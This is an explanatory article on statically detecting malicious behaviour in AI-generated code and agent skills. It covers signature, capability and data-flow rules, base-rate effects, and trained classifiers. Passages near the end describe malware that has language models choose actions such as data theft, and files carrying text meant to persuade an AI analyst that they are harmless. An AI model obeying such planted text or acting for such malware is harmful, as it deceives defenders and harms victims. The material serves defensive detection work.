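# Detecting offensive cyber capability in AI-generated code without executing it

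## Offensive code and what it means to judge it without running it

Malware is software written to act against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on. Examples include spyware, covert remote access tools, and ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. A defender who meets an unfamiliar program can use dynamic analysis, which means running the program, usually on an isolated machine, and recording what it does. The defender can also use static analysis, which means examining the program's text or machine instructions to work out what would happen if it ran. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) defines static analysis as inferring properties of code without running it. The method is decades old, but its use on code that language models write on request is recent.

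"Offensive cyber capability" can describe code or an AI system. For code, it means the harmful operations the code could carry out if someone ran it. For an AI system, it means the ability to produce such code or to carry out such operations itself. The two are easy to confuse because the code is often the evidence for the system's ability. A model that writes a working program for spreading across a network has shown that it can write one, provided it did not copy the program from the user's request. But a model that writes something clumsy or harmless may still be able to do much more. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ordinary programming, in which a capable model asked to protect a stored password may use a weak method but can name the flaw when asked to review that code. Examining code is therefore a direct way to judge what the code could do, but it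 gives at most a lower bound on what the system can do. Even that bound holds only if the code works, which often can't be determined by reading alone.

### Malicious code and vulnerable code

The most common definition of malicious code in the glossary kept by NIST, the US standards agency, is software intended to perform an unauthorized process that will harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The author's intent and the owner's authorization are not properties of the code, so examining it without running it can at best establish what the process is and its likely effect.

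Vulnerable code differs from offensive code in that the programmer meant no harm, and the harm comes from somebody else who finds the flaw. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that attackers can exploit, and a weakness as the general kind of defect of which the vulnerability is an instance. Most tools sold or published as security scanners look for such flaws. Hermann and colleagues reviewed 246 static analyzers whose main aim is finding vulnerabilities. Because they selected papers for that aim, the figure doesn't show what share of all scanners have it, but it does indicate that a great deal of effort has gone into such tools. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) observed that much writing on static analysis concerns unintentional errors, and that such tools help less against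 someone who inserts malicious code on purpose. The standard catalogue of weaknesses, MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, does cover deliberate harm in its entry *Embedded Malicious Code*, which is for products whose code appears to be malicious.

Malicious programs are usually vulnerable as well. Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino (2026), in *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers*, ran vulnerability scanners over the leaked source code of 658 pieces of malware and found at least one catalogued weakness in 591 of them (89.82%). This was a low bar, since the most common finding by far was a general category for poor code quality. Still, finding a weakness in code doesn't show whether its author meant harm. General measures of code quality hardly helped to distinguish malware from harmless code either. In the 463 malware codebases that the measuring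 tool could process, the median complexity per function was 2.58, against 2.01 to 2.66 in three sets of harmless projects. Malware had fewer comments (a median of 13% of lines, against 26 to 29%), but Vouvoutsis and colleagues concluded that quality metrics do not set it apart.

AI-written code shows the reverse combination, flaws without any harmful purpose. Rahman and colleagues gave a range of models programming tasks with hidden security tests. For eleven open-weight models, between 24% and 60% of the working programs failed a security test. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, the share was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Static analyzers raised a relevant finding on 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the flaw typically being a missing check, which leaves no pattern for a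 rule to match. Malicious code is easier to detect in this respect, because a program that encrypts files has to contain the instructions for doing so or fetch them from somewhere. Results for vulnerability scanners, good or bad, therefore do not carry over to malware detection.

### A program that encrypts files

Suppose a program lists the files in a folder, writes an encrypted copy of each, and deletes the originals. It could be ransomware, or a backup tool that replaces readable files with encrypted ones. The two differ in who decided to run the program, who holds the key, and whether the owner can get the files back. Some of these differences may leave traces in the code, such as a payment demand, a key sent to a remote address, or a function for restoring the files, but the owner's consent does not. A capability rule, which infers an operation from features found in the code, could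 correctly report "encrypts files" for both programs.

Real detectors have the same difficulty with more ordinary operations. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examines scanners for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. One scanner flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for managing software development kits, because the download source could be compromised. That risk is real but does not make the command malicious, and the command alone does not show what the downloaded code will do.

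### The forms of a program

How much a static examination can find depends on the program's form. Programmers and language models write source code, which is text with names, comments and structure. A compiler usually translates it first into an intermediate representation (IR), an internal form suited to analysis and optimization, and then into a binary, which contains the machine instructions that a processor executes. LLVM IR is the best-known IR. Compilers for some languages, such as Java, instead produce bytecode, which a virtual machine executes. Java bytecode normally keeps the names of classes and methods.

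Each step discards some information. The source of the file-encrypting program might have a function with a telling name, a comment explaining it, a loop over the files, and a record type that holds each file's path and size. In the intermediate representation, the comments and layout are gone and the loop has become a test followed by a jump, but functions and the types of values mostly remain. In the binary, the record survives only as memory accesses at certain offsets. The compiler may also have merged functions into one another, unrolled loops and reordered instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) explains that these changes further obscure the relation between source and binary. Calls to the operating system usually remain in some form, because the program needs them to reach the files.

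The loss is permanent because compilation is many-to-one. *Decaf* (2026) gives the example of a structure of two integers and an array of two integers, which can compile to identical code, making it impossible to tell from the binary which one the programmer wrote. Decompilation, the reconstruction of approximate source code from a binary, therefore involves guessing. In an example from *Idioms* (2025), a structure representing a date and time was decompiled into a nameless array of integers.

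Even the earlier step of recovering the instructions can go wrong. Raff and colleagues note that binaries mix instructions with data, and that one misread byte can misalign a simple disassembler with the real instructions. Conventional decompilers then produce output that stays close to the program's behaviour but is hard to read. Language models produce more readable code, but Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that it may be syntactically flawless and still subtly change what the program does. There is little published evidence on whether decompiled code preserves the program's behaviour. Of the 116 machine-learning studies of decompilation methods that Shimane and colleagues compared, 89 supported their claims by matching the output against a reference, and far fewer executed the recovered code. Decompiled code is a reconstruction, so errors in it can lead to a wrong verdict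 on the original program.

AI-generated code normally leaves the model as source text, which contains more information than any later form. Some of that information can mislead, because names and comments record what the writer claims about the code, and those claims may be false. Rahman and colleagues removed every comment before asking a model to review a program, so that it had to reason from the code rather than rely on the developer's description. Someone who later receives the program in compiled form sees neither the names and comments nor much of the code's structure.

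### Reading code against running it

Dynamic analysis runs a program in a sandbox or virtual machine, where monitoring tools record the files it creates, the changes it makes to the system and its contact with outside servers, as *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025) describes. This gives direct evidence of behaviour, but only of behaviour that occurs during the run. Static analysis can in principle consider every execution path, according to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), whereas *Code2Image* (2021) notes that dynamic analysis can reason only about the paths it observes. If the file-encrypting program waits for a certain date, a sandbox run on any other day will miss the encryption. Code size can also limit coverage. In tests on Android apps, *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools to Combat Anti-Runtime Analysis* (2025)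 attributes the lower coverage of harmless apps to their larger codebases. Many malware families also behave differently once they detect a sandbox, according to *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026).

Static analysis cannot read code that a program downloads or unpacks only when it runs. Obfuscation, which makes code harder to follow without changing what it does, can hide the purpose of the code that is present. Large programs also have far too many paths to follow one by one, and a mathematical result rules out a perfect detector, whether static or dynamic.

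*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) applied both static analysis and execution to published agent skills. Static analysis flagged 303 listings as threats and running them flagged 44, with only 11 flagged by both. These counts do not show which method is more accurate, because each used its own score and threshold, and a disagreement does not show which was right. They suggest that the methods detect different things. Static analysis found unvetted third-party components in 703 listings, while running the skills found them in only one, presumably because a declared dependency can be read whether or not anything loads it. Running the skills found compromise that spread beyond the component where it began in 730 listings, compared with 526 for static analysis.

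How static and dynamic analysis compare in time and effort depends on whether a program or a person reads the code. An automated static check takes little enough computation to run on every incoming item, and Raff and colleagues estimate that deployed detectors handle billions of items a day. A human expert needs hours to weeks to analyze a single binary in detail. Dynamic analysis needs a prepared environment and enough time for the program to act. Unlike reading the code, it also runs the risk that hostile code will escape if the isolation fails.

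AI-generated code adds a further reason to judge code before running it, or without running it at all. The developer of a chat model supplies text and generally cannot see the machine on which a user runs it. Coding assistants leave even less time for a check because, as Raff and colleagues observe, they run the code they write in order to improve it. The first run may then take place on the user's own computer, among the user's files, and if the program is ransomware, observing its behaviour there comes too late. The code can sometimes be run in a sandbox first, but much model output is a fragment that will not run without the rest of a project. In those cases, reading is the only check available before the code is put to use.

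### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

The usual measures of a detector are simple, but they mislead when harmful items are rare. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. Precision depends on the first two and also on the base rate, the share of all examined items that are harmful, which is a property of the traffic and lies outside the detector's control:

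precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If 100 of a model's million outputs are harmful, a detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 95 of the harmful outputs and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 9% of these roughly 1,095 alarms are correct. Raising recall to 100% would leave precision at about 9%, but lowering the false positive rate would raise it substantially, as these figures at 95% recall show.

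| Harmful items per million | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms (about) | Precision (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 475,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, about half the alarms are correct when the false positive rate equals the base rate, and a detector needs a false positive rate well below the base rate to do much better. The last row shows the same detector as the first, tested on a collection that is half malware. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warns that both can mislead if the test data contain too large a share of harmful items, as they do here. It notes that malware detection experiments usually assume far more malware than users encounter.

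In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument about intrusion detection, the search for attacks in network or system activity. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) returned to it and reported that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, while rare exceptions reached one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, a rate that can look excellent in a results table, our million outputs produce 1,000 false alarms. If an analyst needs an hour for each, clearing them takes about 25 working weeks.

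Even people who know about the base-rate effect in theory can underestimate it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that its developers ran on a live stream from numerous clients. It produced far more false positives than they had expected, which they attributed to the base rate. They recommended not using such a detector to raise alerts directly, or at least filtering its findings first, for example with a list of commands known to be harmless.

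## Rules that match known files and name program capabilities

The oldest form of static detection compares a program with prewritten rules. These rules differ mainly in how much a program can change before they stop matching it. A file hash stops matching after any change, while a capability rule can match programs that share no author, text or purpose.

### File hashes

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number. The same file always gives the same number, and two different files practically never share one. A defender can keep a list of hashes of known malware and check each incoming file's hash against it. A match almost certainly means the file is the listed one, so nearly all false alarms come from mistakes in the list.

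Hash matching fails if even one character of a file changes, because the new hash is unrelated to the old one. If a language model writes the file-encrypting program twice and names one variable differently the second time, the list needs two entries, and someone has to have examined each version first. Hashes are better suited to how Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) used them in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, which was to group agent skills with identical contents so that no skill appeared in both the tuning and test data for their detector. They caution that this catches only exact copies and can miss near-copies.

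### YARA rules

A signature is a fixed pattern of bytes or text that identifies known malware even when the rest of the file has changed. YARA is a widely used tool for writing and matching such patterns. As the documentation of YARA explains, the author of a rule lists text strings in quotation marks and byte sequences in curly brackets, then adds a logical condition. Each string counts as true if the file contains it and false otherwise. A rule for the ransomware version of the file-encrypting program might look like this:

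```
rule encrypts_and_demands_payment
{
    strings:
        $note  = "your files have been encrypted" nocase
        $table = { 63 7C 77 7B F2 6B 6F C5 }
    condition:
        $note and $table
}
```

The first string is part of a payment demand, in upper or lower case. The second is the start of a table of constants found in many implementations of AES, a common encryption method. The condition requires both. The rule still matches if the author renames every function, but not if the demand is worded differently. It also fails if the program uses the operating system's encryption, because the table is then in another file. Without the first string, the rule would also match the backup tool and much other software that includes its own copy of AES.

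### Patterns on syntax trees

YARA treats a file as a sequence of bytes, so an extra space or a different variable name can break a match on source code. Semgrep, an open-source scanner for source code, avoids this by comparing trees. A parser first turns the source into a syntax tree, in which a loop is one node and the statements inside it are its branches. Spacing and comments play no part in the comparison. The author of a rule writes a pattern that resembles ordinary code with gaps in it, and Semgrep searches the tree for that shape. This pattern finds Python loops that delete files one after another:

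```
for $FILE in $FILES:
    ...
    os.remove($FILE)
    ...
```

The names with a dollar sign can stand for anything, but both uses of `$FILE` must stand for the same thing. The three dots stand for any number of statements, including none. The pattern would match the file-encrypting program whatever its variables are called and whatever else happens in the loop. It would also match a script that deletes temporary files. It would miss a program that deletes files through a different library function, so a thorough rule lists the alternatives. The method also needs source code, so an analyst would have to decompile a binary first.

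### Following data from source to sink

A pattern can show that a program reads a password file and contacts a server, but not that it sends the password to the server. Data-flow rules check for that connection. Each rule lists sources, where sensitive data enter the program, and sinks, where those data could do harm. The analyzer marks every value that comes from a source, along with any value copied or computed from a marked one. If a marked value reaches a sink, the analyzer reports a finding.

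*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-part version of this check, with a transformation in the middle. Code that reads credentials, encodes them in base64 (a way of writing any data as plain text) and sends them over the web has all three parts, so it gets the maximum score for the check.

In the file-encrypting program, a rule can follow the encryption key. With key generation as its source and the network as its sink, the rule would match if the program sends the key to a remote address, but not if the key stays on the machine. This distinguishes ransomware from a backup tool better than any single line of code does. The rule can still be wrong, because a company's backup software may well store its keys on a central server, and some ransomware never sends its key in readable form. The analysis is also approximate. Following values through every function and file of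 a large program is slow, while an analyzer that stops at the edge of each function misses the flows that cross it.

### capa

An unfamiliar binary is harder to write rules for because it has neither readable source nor a known signature. Ballenthin and Raabe (2020) introduced *capa*, a free tool for such binaries from FLARE, a reverse-engineering team at the security company Mandiant. According to Mandiant's *capa* project site, YARA primarily searches for byte sequences, whereas capa's rules describe features of the code. The tool now comes with more than 890 rules.

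capa works in two steps, the first of which extracts features from the file. Some belong to the file as a whole, such as its text strings, the names of its sections, and the functions it imports from the operating system or exports to other programs. Others only become visible after disassembly, which turns the machine code back into readable instructions and reconstructs the order in which they can run. These include calls to operating-system functions, particular instructions, numbers, and references to strings. In the second step, a logic engine checks which rules the features satisfy.

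Each rule has a scope, the stretch of code in which its features must occur together. In *capa @ BruCON 23*, Ballenthin lists four scopes, from most specific to most general: instruction, basic block, function and file. A basic block is a run of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. Scope matters because a large program contains almost every common feature somewhere. If one function makes a network call and an unrelated one uses the number 6, a rule that requires both in the same basic block will not match.

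The rule for "create TCP socket", for example, requires the numbers 2, 1 and 6 and a call to either `socket` or `WSASocket`, all within one basic block. A programmer passes these numbers to request an internet address, a continuous stream of data, and the TCP protocol. Rules can count features and combine them with logical operators. When a rule matches, capa can show where in the binary it found each feature, so an analyst can check the conclusion.

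Each rule also has a name, a group of related rules and, in many cases, a technique from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. One such technique is "Data Encrypted for Impact", the defining step of ransomware. By 2021, the collection had grown from 260 rules to 579, and more than half had an ATT&CK technique (Ballenthin, Raabe and colleagues, *capa 2.0*, 2021). The mapping lets analysts describe low-level findings in the vocabulary of threat reports. It shows that attackers have used an operation, but not everyone who uses that operation is an attacker.

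Ballenthin and Raabe demonstrated capa on a training sample from a malware analysis textbook. The program opens a TCP connection, sends and receives data, compares what it receives with the words "sleep" and "exec", and can start a new process. capa described these capabilities, and the two analysts inferred from the combination that the program was a backdoor through which a remote server could run any program. FLARE says capa can suggest that a file is a backdoor, but a legitimate remote administration program might have much the same capabilities.

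A Windows build of the file-encrypting program would give rules of this kind the following features to match.

| What the program does | Features in the binary | What a rule reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the files in a folder | Calls to `FindFirstFile` and `FindNextFile` | Enumerates files |
| Encrypts the contents | A known AES routine, or its constants | Encrypts data with AES |
| Saves the encrypted copy | Calls to `CreateFile` and `WriteFile` | Writes files |
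| Deletes the original | A call to `DeleteFile` | Deletes files |

Every row correctly describes both the ransomware and the backup tool. A match on another rule, such as one for deleting the recovery copies that Windows keeps, could raise suspicion, because ransomware often deletes them to prevent restoration. But an administrator short of disk space may delete them too.

A rule can match correctly without being useful to an analyst. Ballenthin and colleagues wrote a rule for `cpuid`, an instruction that retrieves information about the processor, because they mostly saw it in malware that was checking for a virtual machine. But the instruction occurs in around 15% of all executables, since ordinary library routines for copying memory use it to choose the fastest method. Version 2.0 of capa therefore recognizes common library functions and skips the code inside them. Such functions made up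 28% of the roughly 186,000 functions in a test collection of 206 files. Rules can still match the name of a recognized function, and one rule identifies AES from the Crypto++ library this way.

capa reads Windows and Linux executables, .NET modules and raw machine code. Since version 7 it has also read sandbox reports, which Mandiant recommends for samples with packed or obfuscated code. That use is no longer static analysis. Source text is not among the formats that FLARE lists. Anyone who wants to use capa on a language model's output has to compile the code first. For a Python or JavaScript program, which people usually distribute as source, syntax and data-flow rules are the nearest equivalent.

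### Combining rules in SkillsMetric

Scanners for agent skills usually need several kinds of rule, because a skill can contain scripts, instructions in plain English, or both. SkillsMetric runs five checks on each skill:

- Pattern density: more than 50 text patterns for dangerous keywords and constructs, weighted and adjusted for length.
- Statistical anomaly: measures of whether the bytes have an unusual distribution, as encoded or encrypted data do.
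- Data flow: the chain from credentials through encoding to the network.
- Import anomaly: combinations of software packages that are rare in harmless skills.
- Capability mismatch: differences between what the skill's description declares and what its code does.

The final score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted sum of the five checks' results plus a bonus of up to 10 points when several checks trigger at once. Data flow has the largest weight (0.30) because complete chains are rare in harmless code. Capability mismatch has the smallest (0.10). It comes closest to assessing intent because it compares a skill's stated purpose with its code, but capability declarations in harmless skills are so inconsistent that the result is noisy. A score of 25 or more counts as a detection.

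Chen and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones. They made 199 of the malicious samples by inserting attacks into real harmless skills, and wrote most of the others from scratch. In a single run, the system had a recall of 62.4% and a precision of 63.4%, and results varied widely between kinds of attack. These figures imply about 96 false alarms, a false positive rate of nearly 5%. In a second evaluation, which averaged results over five divisions of the data, precision rose to 89.4% while recall hardly changed. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is puzzling because they set the weights by hand, so the system had little to learn from the data.

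Neither precision figure would hold in ordinary use, because almost 12% of the test skills were malicious. If one skill in a thousand were malicious, precision would be about 1% with the single-run figures and about 6% with the better ones.

The system's strength is its speed. It scored 138,133 published skills in about 16 minutes, or 142 a second, and flagged 1.75% of them. To stay within download limits, this scan covered only each skill's main instruction file, not the accompanying scripts, where malicious code usually sits. Chen and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring skills by hand and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as those for penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses). They propose using the rules as a first filter and passing uncertain cases to a language model, which can review only about one skill a second.

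### Why a match counts only as evidence

Truong-Le and colleagues combined existing collections of YARA rules with the text patterns of OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a Microsoft tool for finding backdoors in open-source packages. This gave them 115,209 rules, of which 58,674 remained after they removed duplicates and unusable rules. They also reviewed how serious a match on each remaining rule would be. For example, accessing a standard system folder is low severity, while opening a network socket by hand is medium severity because both malware and legitimate programs do it. Sending out environment variables, which often hold passwords, is high severity.

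Even a high-severity match does not decide the verdict in their system. A language model receives the matches, the skill's text and the record of a sandbox run, and weighs them against the skill's stated purpose. Their tests of existing scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills show why they were cautious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
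| YARA rule collections | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |

The YARA collections produced more matches on harmless skills (106 on average) than on malicious ones (60), and the medians were almost equal, so the number of matches indicated almost nothing about whether a skill was malicious. These were general-purpose rules that weren't written for this kind of file, and a narrow rule for a known piece of malware could do far better. Still, the result suggests that adding more rules of the same kind would not help.

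Truong-Le and colleagues then varied the evidence they gave their own language model. Given only each skill's text, it detected 54 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones. Adding the rule matches cut the false alarms to three but also cut the detections to 28. Adding the sandbox record instead gave 63 detections and five false alarms, and adding both gave 68 detections and five false alarms. The rules therefore helped somewhat when combined with evidence of behaviour, but each configuration was run only once on a small test set, and many of the harmless samples came from a public list that the researchers had not checked themselves.

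One of the five false alarms was a research tool whose installation instructions download a script and run it immediately. The tool also sends a secret key to an outside service, which it must do to log in.

### Rules for malware that calls an AI model

The same techniques can reveal whether a program uses AI. A program that consults a language model usually contains its prompts and the web address where the provider accepts requests. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, that searches for these traces. CAIRN has up to 24 filters, including one for the addresses of providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, one for software that runs a model locally, and one for text meant to persuade an AI analyst that the file is harmless.

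CAIRN uses only metadata, so its user doesn't download or run the suspicious file. The metadata can include strings from the file, antivirus labels, and records of sandbox runs. A match based on a sandbox record is only partly static, because someone else has already run the program.

YARA rules then sort the findings into three tiers. The first shows only that AI-related traces are present, as they would be in an ordinary chatbot application. The second requires combinations of traces that suggest the program uses the AI operationally, and the third matches the fingerprints of known malware families. Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA para decidir* (2026) reports that Fetterman expected to find dozens of documented cases but found only nine families, several of them researchers' demonstrations. Months of work with CAIRN added 20 samples that nobody had publicly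 reported.

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) presents CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program, as the first reported case of autonomous AI control of malware. The program has four commercial language models vote on its next step from a fixed menu, which includes stealing data and making itself permanent on the machine. Static analysis confirmed the design of this voting loop, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*. The copy Talos examined had placeholders instead of access keys, so the researchers never saw it run from start to finish. They also found no sign of its use against real victims. Reading the code could show which actions were available but not which one the program would take, because that would have depended on the models' answers.

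Whether malware calls an AI model is a separate question from whether an AI wrote it. A language model could write the entire file-encrypting program without including a prompt or provider address, and CAIRN's filters for these would then find nothing. A person could also write every line of a program that calls four models. Published counts sometimes combine the two categories. Arctic Wolf, a security company, recorded more than 22,000 files that matched AI-focused YARA rules between February 2025 and February 2026, but the total includes both AI-generated code and programs that contact an AI service when they run, so it can't be used as a count of either AI-written malware or malware that uses AI.

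## Classifiers trained on file features and raw bytes

People write detection rules by hand, but a trained classifier learns its criteria from files already labeled malicious or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters until its output separates the two groups as well as possible. The classifier can then flag a file that matches no existing rule. But it can also learn differences between the two groups that are unrelated to what the programs do when they run.

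Most of this research concerns Windows programs in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file begins with headers that record details such as the intended processor and the time of compilation. The sections after the headers hold the machine code, its data, and resources such as icons.

### Collecting and labelling files

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 3.2 million files. Each day from September 2023 to December 2024, Joyce and colleagues identified files that had just been submitted for the first time to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They checked the results again at least 90 days later, because antivirus companies often recognize new malware only after an update. They labeled a file harmless if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if at least five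 unrelated products flagged it. They discarded everything in between.

Antivirus votes can label millions of files, far more than experts could examine by hand. But malware that every product still misses after a month is labeled harmless, and a classifier trained on it learns to repeat the mistake. Discarding the disputed files also makes the test easier than real use, where a detector has to judge them too. Anderson and Roth (2018) were stricter in *EMBER*, the first dataset in the series. They accepted a file as malicious only if more than 40 products flagged it, and they called the resulting dataset relatively easy for that reason.

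Copyright prevents researchers from publishing most harmless programs. The EMBER datasets therefore contain file hashes and extracted features, and anyone who wants the files has to download them from VirusTotal. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) released nearly 10 million malware files, altered so they cannot run, but only features for the harmless half of the dataset. Using only open-source programs as harmless examples would avoid the copyright problem. However, in a 2026 paper on generative AI in security, Raff and colleagues warn that a classifier trained this way would have little basis for judging commercial software and might misjudge some of the most widely used programs in the world.

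The last step before training is to set some files aside for testing. Joyce and colleagues trained on the first 52 weeks of their collection and tested on the final 12, because a deployed detector also has to classify files newer than its training data. They removed near-duplicates only within each week, so slightly altered copies of programs from the training period could still appear in the test set, which would raise the scores.

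### Turning a file into numbers

The usual classifiers need every file in the form of a list of numbers of the same length. Anderson and Roth built this list from eight groups of features, five of which require software that can parse the PE format:

- General information: file size, the number of imported functions, and whether the file has a digital signature.
- Headers: compilation time, target processor, and the versions of the linker and operating system.
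- Imports: the operating-system functions that the program names in its import table.
- Exports: the functions that the file offers to other programs.
- Sections: the name, size and entropy of each.

The other three can be computed for any file. One summarizes the readable text, for example by counting web addresses and file paths. The byte histogram counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. The third combines byte values with entropy, which measures how evenly a stretch of data uses the available values:

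H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of bytes that have a particular value, and the sum runs over all values that occur. In the eight bytes AAAABBCD, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits per byte. Eight identical bytes would give 0, and a stretch that used all 256 values equally often would give the maximum of 8. Compressed and encrypted data come close to 8, while the code section in Anderson and Roth's example file has an entropy of about 6.4. They measured entropy in a 2,048-byte window that they moved through the file in steps of 1,024 bytes.

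High entropy shows that part of the file itself is compressed or encrypted, not that the program encrypts anything. The file-encrypting program from the first section could have ordinary entropy, because it produces encrypted data only when it runs. A harmless installer, which carries compressed files, could have entropy near the maximum.

The possible names of imported functions are too numerous for each to have its own place in the list, so feature hashing assigns them to a fixed number of places, called bins. A hash function turns each name, such as `kernel32.dll:DeleteFileW`, into a bin number, and the software records the name in that bin. Anderson and Roth used 1,024 bins for functions and 256 for libraries. Two unrelated names sometimes fall into the same bin, and the classifier then cannot tell which of them the program imports. But the list has the same length for every file and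 can handle names that did not exist at training time. The complete list had 2,351 numbers in 2018 and has 2,568 in EMBER2024, which adds details of digital signatures, traces left by the build tools, and 88 kinds of error or warning that can arise in parsing the file.

### Fitting the trees and choosing a threshold

The standard classifier for these lists is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the highest section entropy exceeds 7 or whether a certain import bin is empty. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which contains a positive or negative number. The classifier adds up the numbers from all its trees and converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1:

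score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

If three trees give 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 1.1 and the score about 0.75.

Training builds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Suppose the first three trees give a score of 0.75 to both a malicious file, whose correct score is 1, and a harmless file, whose correct score is 0. The remaining errors are 0.25 and −0.75. The training software fits the fourth tree to these errors across all the files, so it favors tests that lower the scores of the harmless file and others like it. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each, and Joyce and colleagues used 500 with up to 64. Such a model can combine features. For example, high entropy can raise the score only when a signature is missing.

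The classifier outputs a score, so the developer has to choose a threshold above which a file counts as malicious, usually one that only a small share of harmless files exceed. In Anderson and Roth's test, a threshold of 0.871 flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless files and about 93% of malicious ones. Lowering the threshold until it flagged 1% of harmless files raised the share of malicious files flagged to just over 98%.

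Measuring very low false positive rates requires very large test sets. Anderson and Roth had 100,000 harmless test files, so a rate of 0.001% would mean one misclassified file, and chance would largely determine the result. Harang and Rudd considered that set too small to reliably measure rates of one in a thousand or below. Their own collection of almost 20 million files includes 2.8 million harmless ones for testing, so a rate of 0.001% would mean about 28 misclassified files. They found that differences between models became stable with 3 to 4 million test files.

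### MalConv: learning from raw bytes

All these features depend on someone's judgement of what matters in a file, and on software that can parse files that may break the format's rules. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a neural network that avoids both by taking the file's bytes directly. It handles up to about two million bytes in four steps.

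1. Byte embedding. A table replaces each byte value with eight numbers, which training adjusts. The raw values would be misleading, because they imply that byte 65 resembles byte 66 more than byte 200, although the meaning of a byte depends on whether it belongs to code, text or an image.
2. Gated convolution. The network divides the file into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each. A filter is a set of weights that responds strongly to a certain kind of pattern. It computes two weighted sums, converts the second into a gate between 0 and 1, and multiplies the first by it. If the first sum is 3, a gate of 0.9 lets through 2.7, while a gate of 0.1 lets through only 0.3.
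3. Global max pooling. For each filter, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file. Two million bytes make 4,000 windows, so 3,999 of the 4,000 responses drop out.
4. Classification. A final part of the network combines the 128 remaining numbers into a score.

Max pooling suits executables because a compiler can arrange the parts of a program in almost any order, and the revealing part may occur only once, so averaging the responses would obscure it. Raff and colleagues also tried training on separate pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes, each given the whole file's label. Accuracy reached up to 95% but was often only 65 to 80% on new data. Most pieces of a malicious file are ordinary code or data, so the network was memorizing harmless material labeled "malicious".

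Processing a whole file at once takes a lot of memory. The embedding step turns a file of two million bytes into 16 million numbers, so a training batch of 256 such files contains about 4 billion. The network's intermediate results normally have to be stored until the weight adjustments are calculated. Training on 400,000 files used all the memory of eight graphics processors for about a week, and training on two million files took a month.

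*Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to avoid this. Max pooling keeps one window per filter, so at most 128 windows affect the result. The method scans the file piece by piece to identify those windows, then recomputes only them for training. It needed 116 times less memory on the original data and removed the limit on file length.

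Long inputs are an even bigger problem for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A standard transformer compares every element of the input with every other, so two million bytes require 4 trillion comparisons. *Bytes to Threats* (2026), which applies a transformer to byte sequences, still lists extreme input length among the major challenges.

### How the two approaches compare

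Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files behind their own dataset, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Model (2018) | Recall at 0.1% false positives | Recall at 1% false positives | Preparation and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on EMBER features | 93.0% | 98.2% | 20 hours to compute features, 3 hours to train |
| MalConv on raw bytes | 92.2% | 97.3% | 10 days on two graphics processors |

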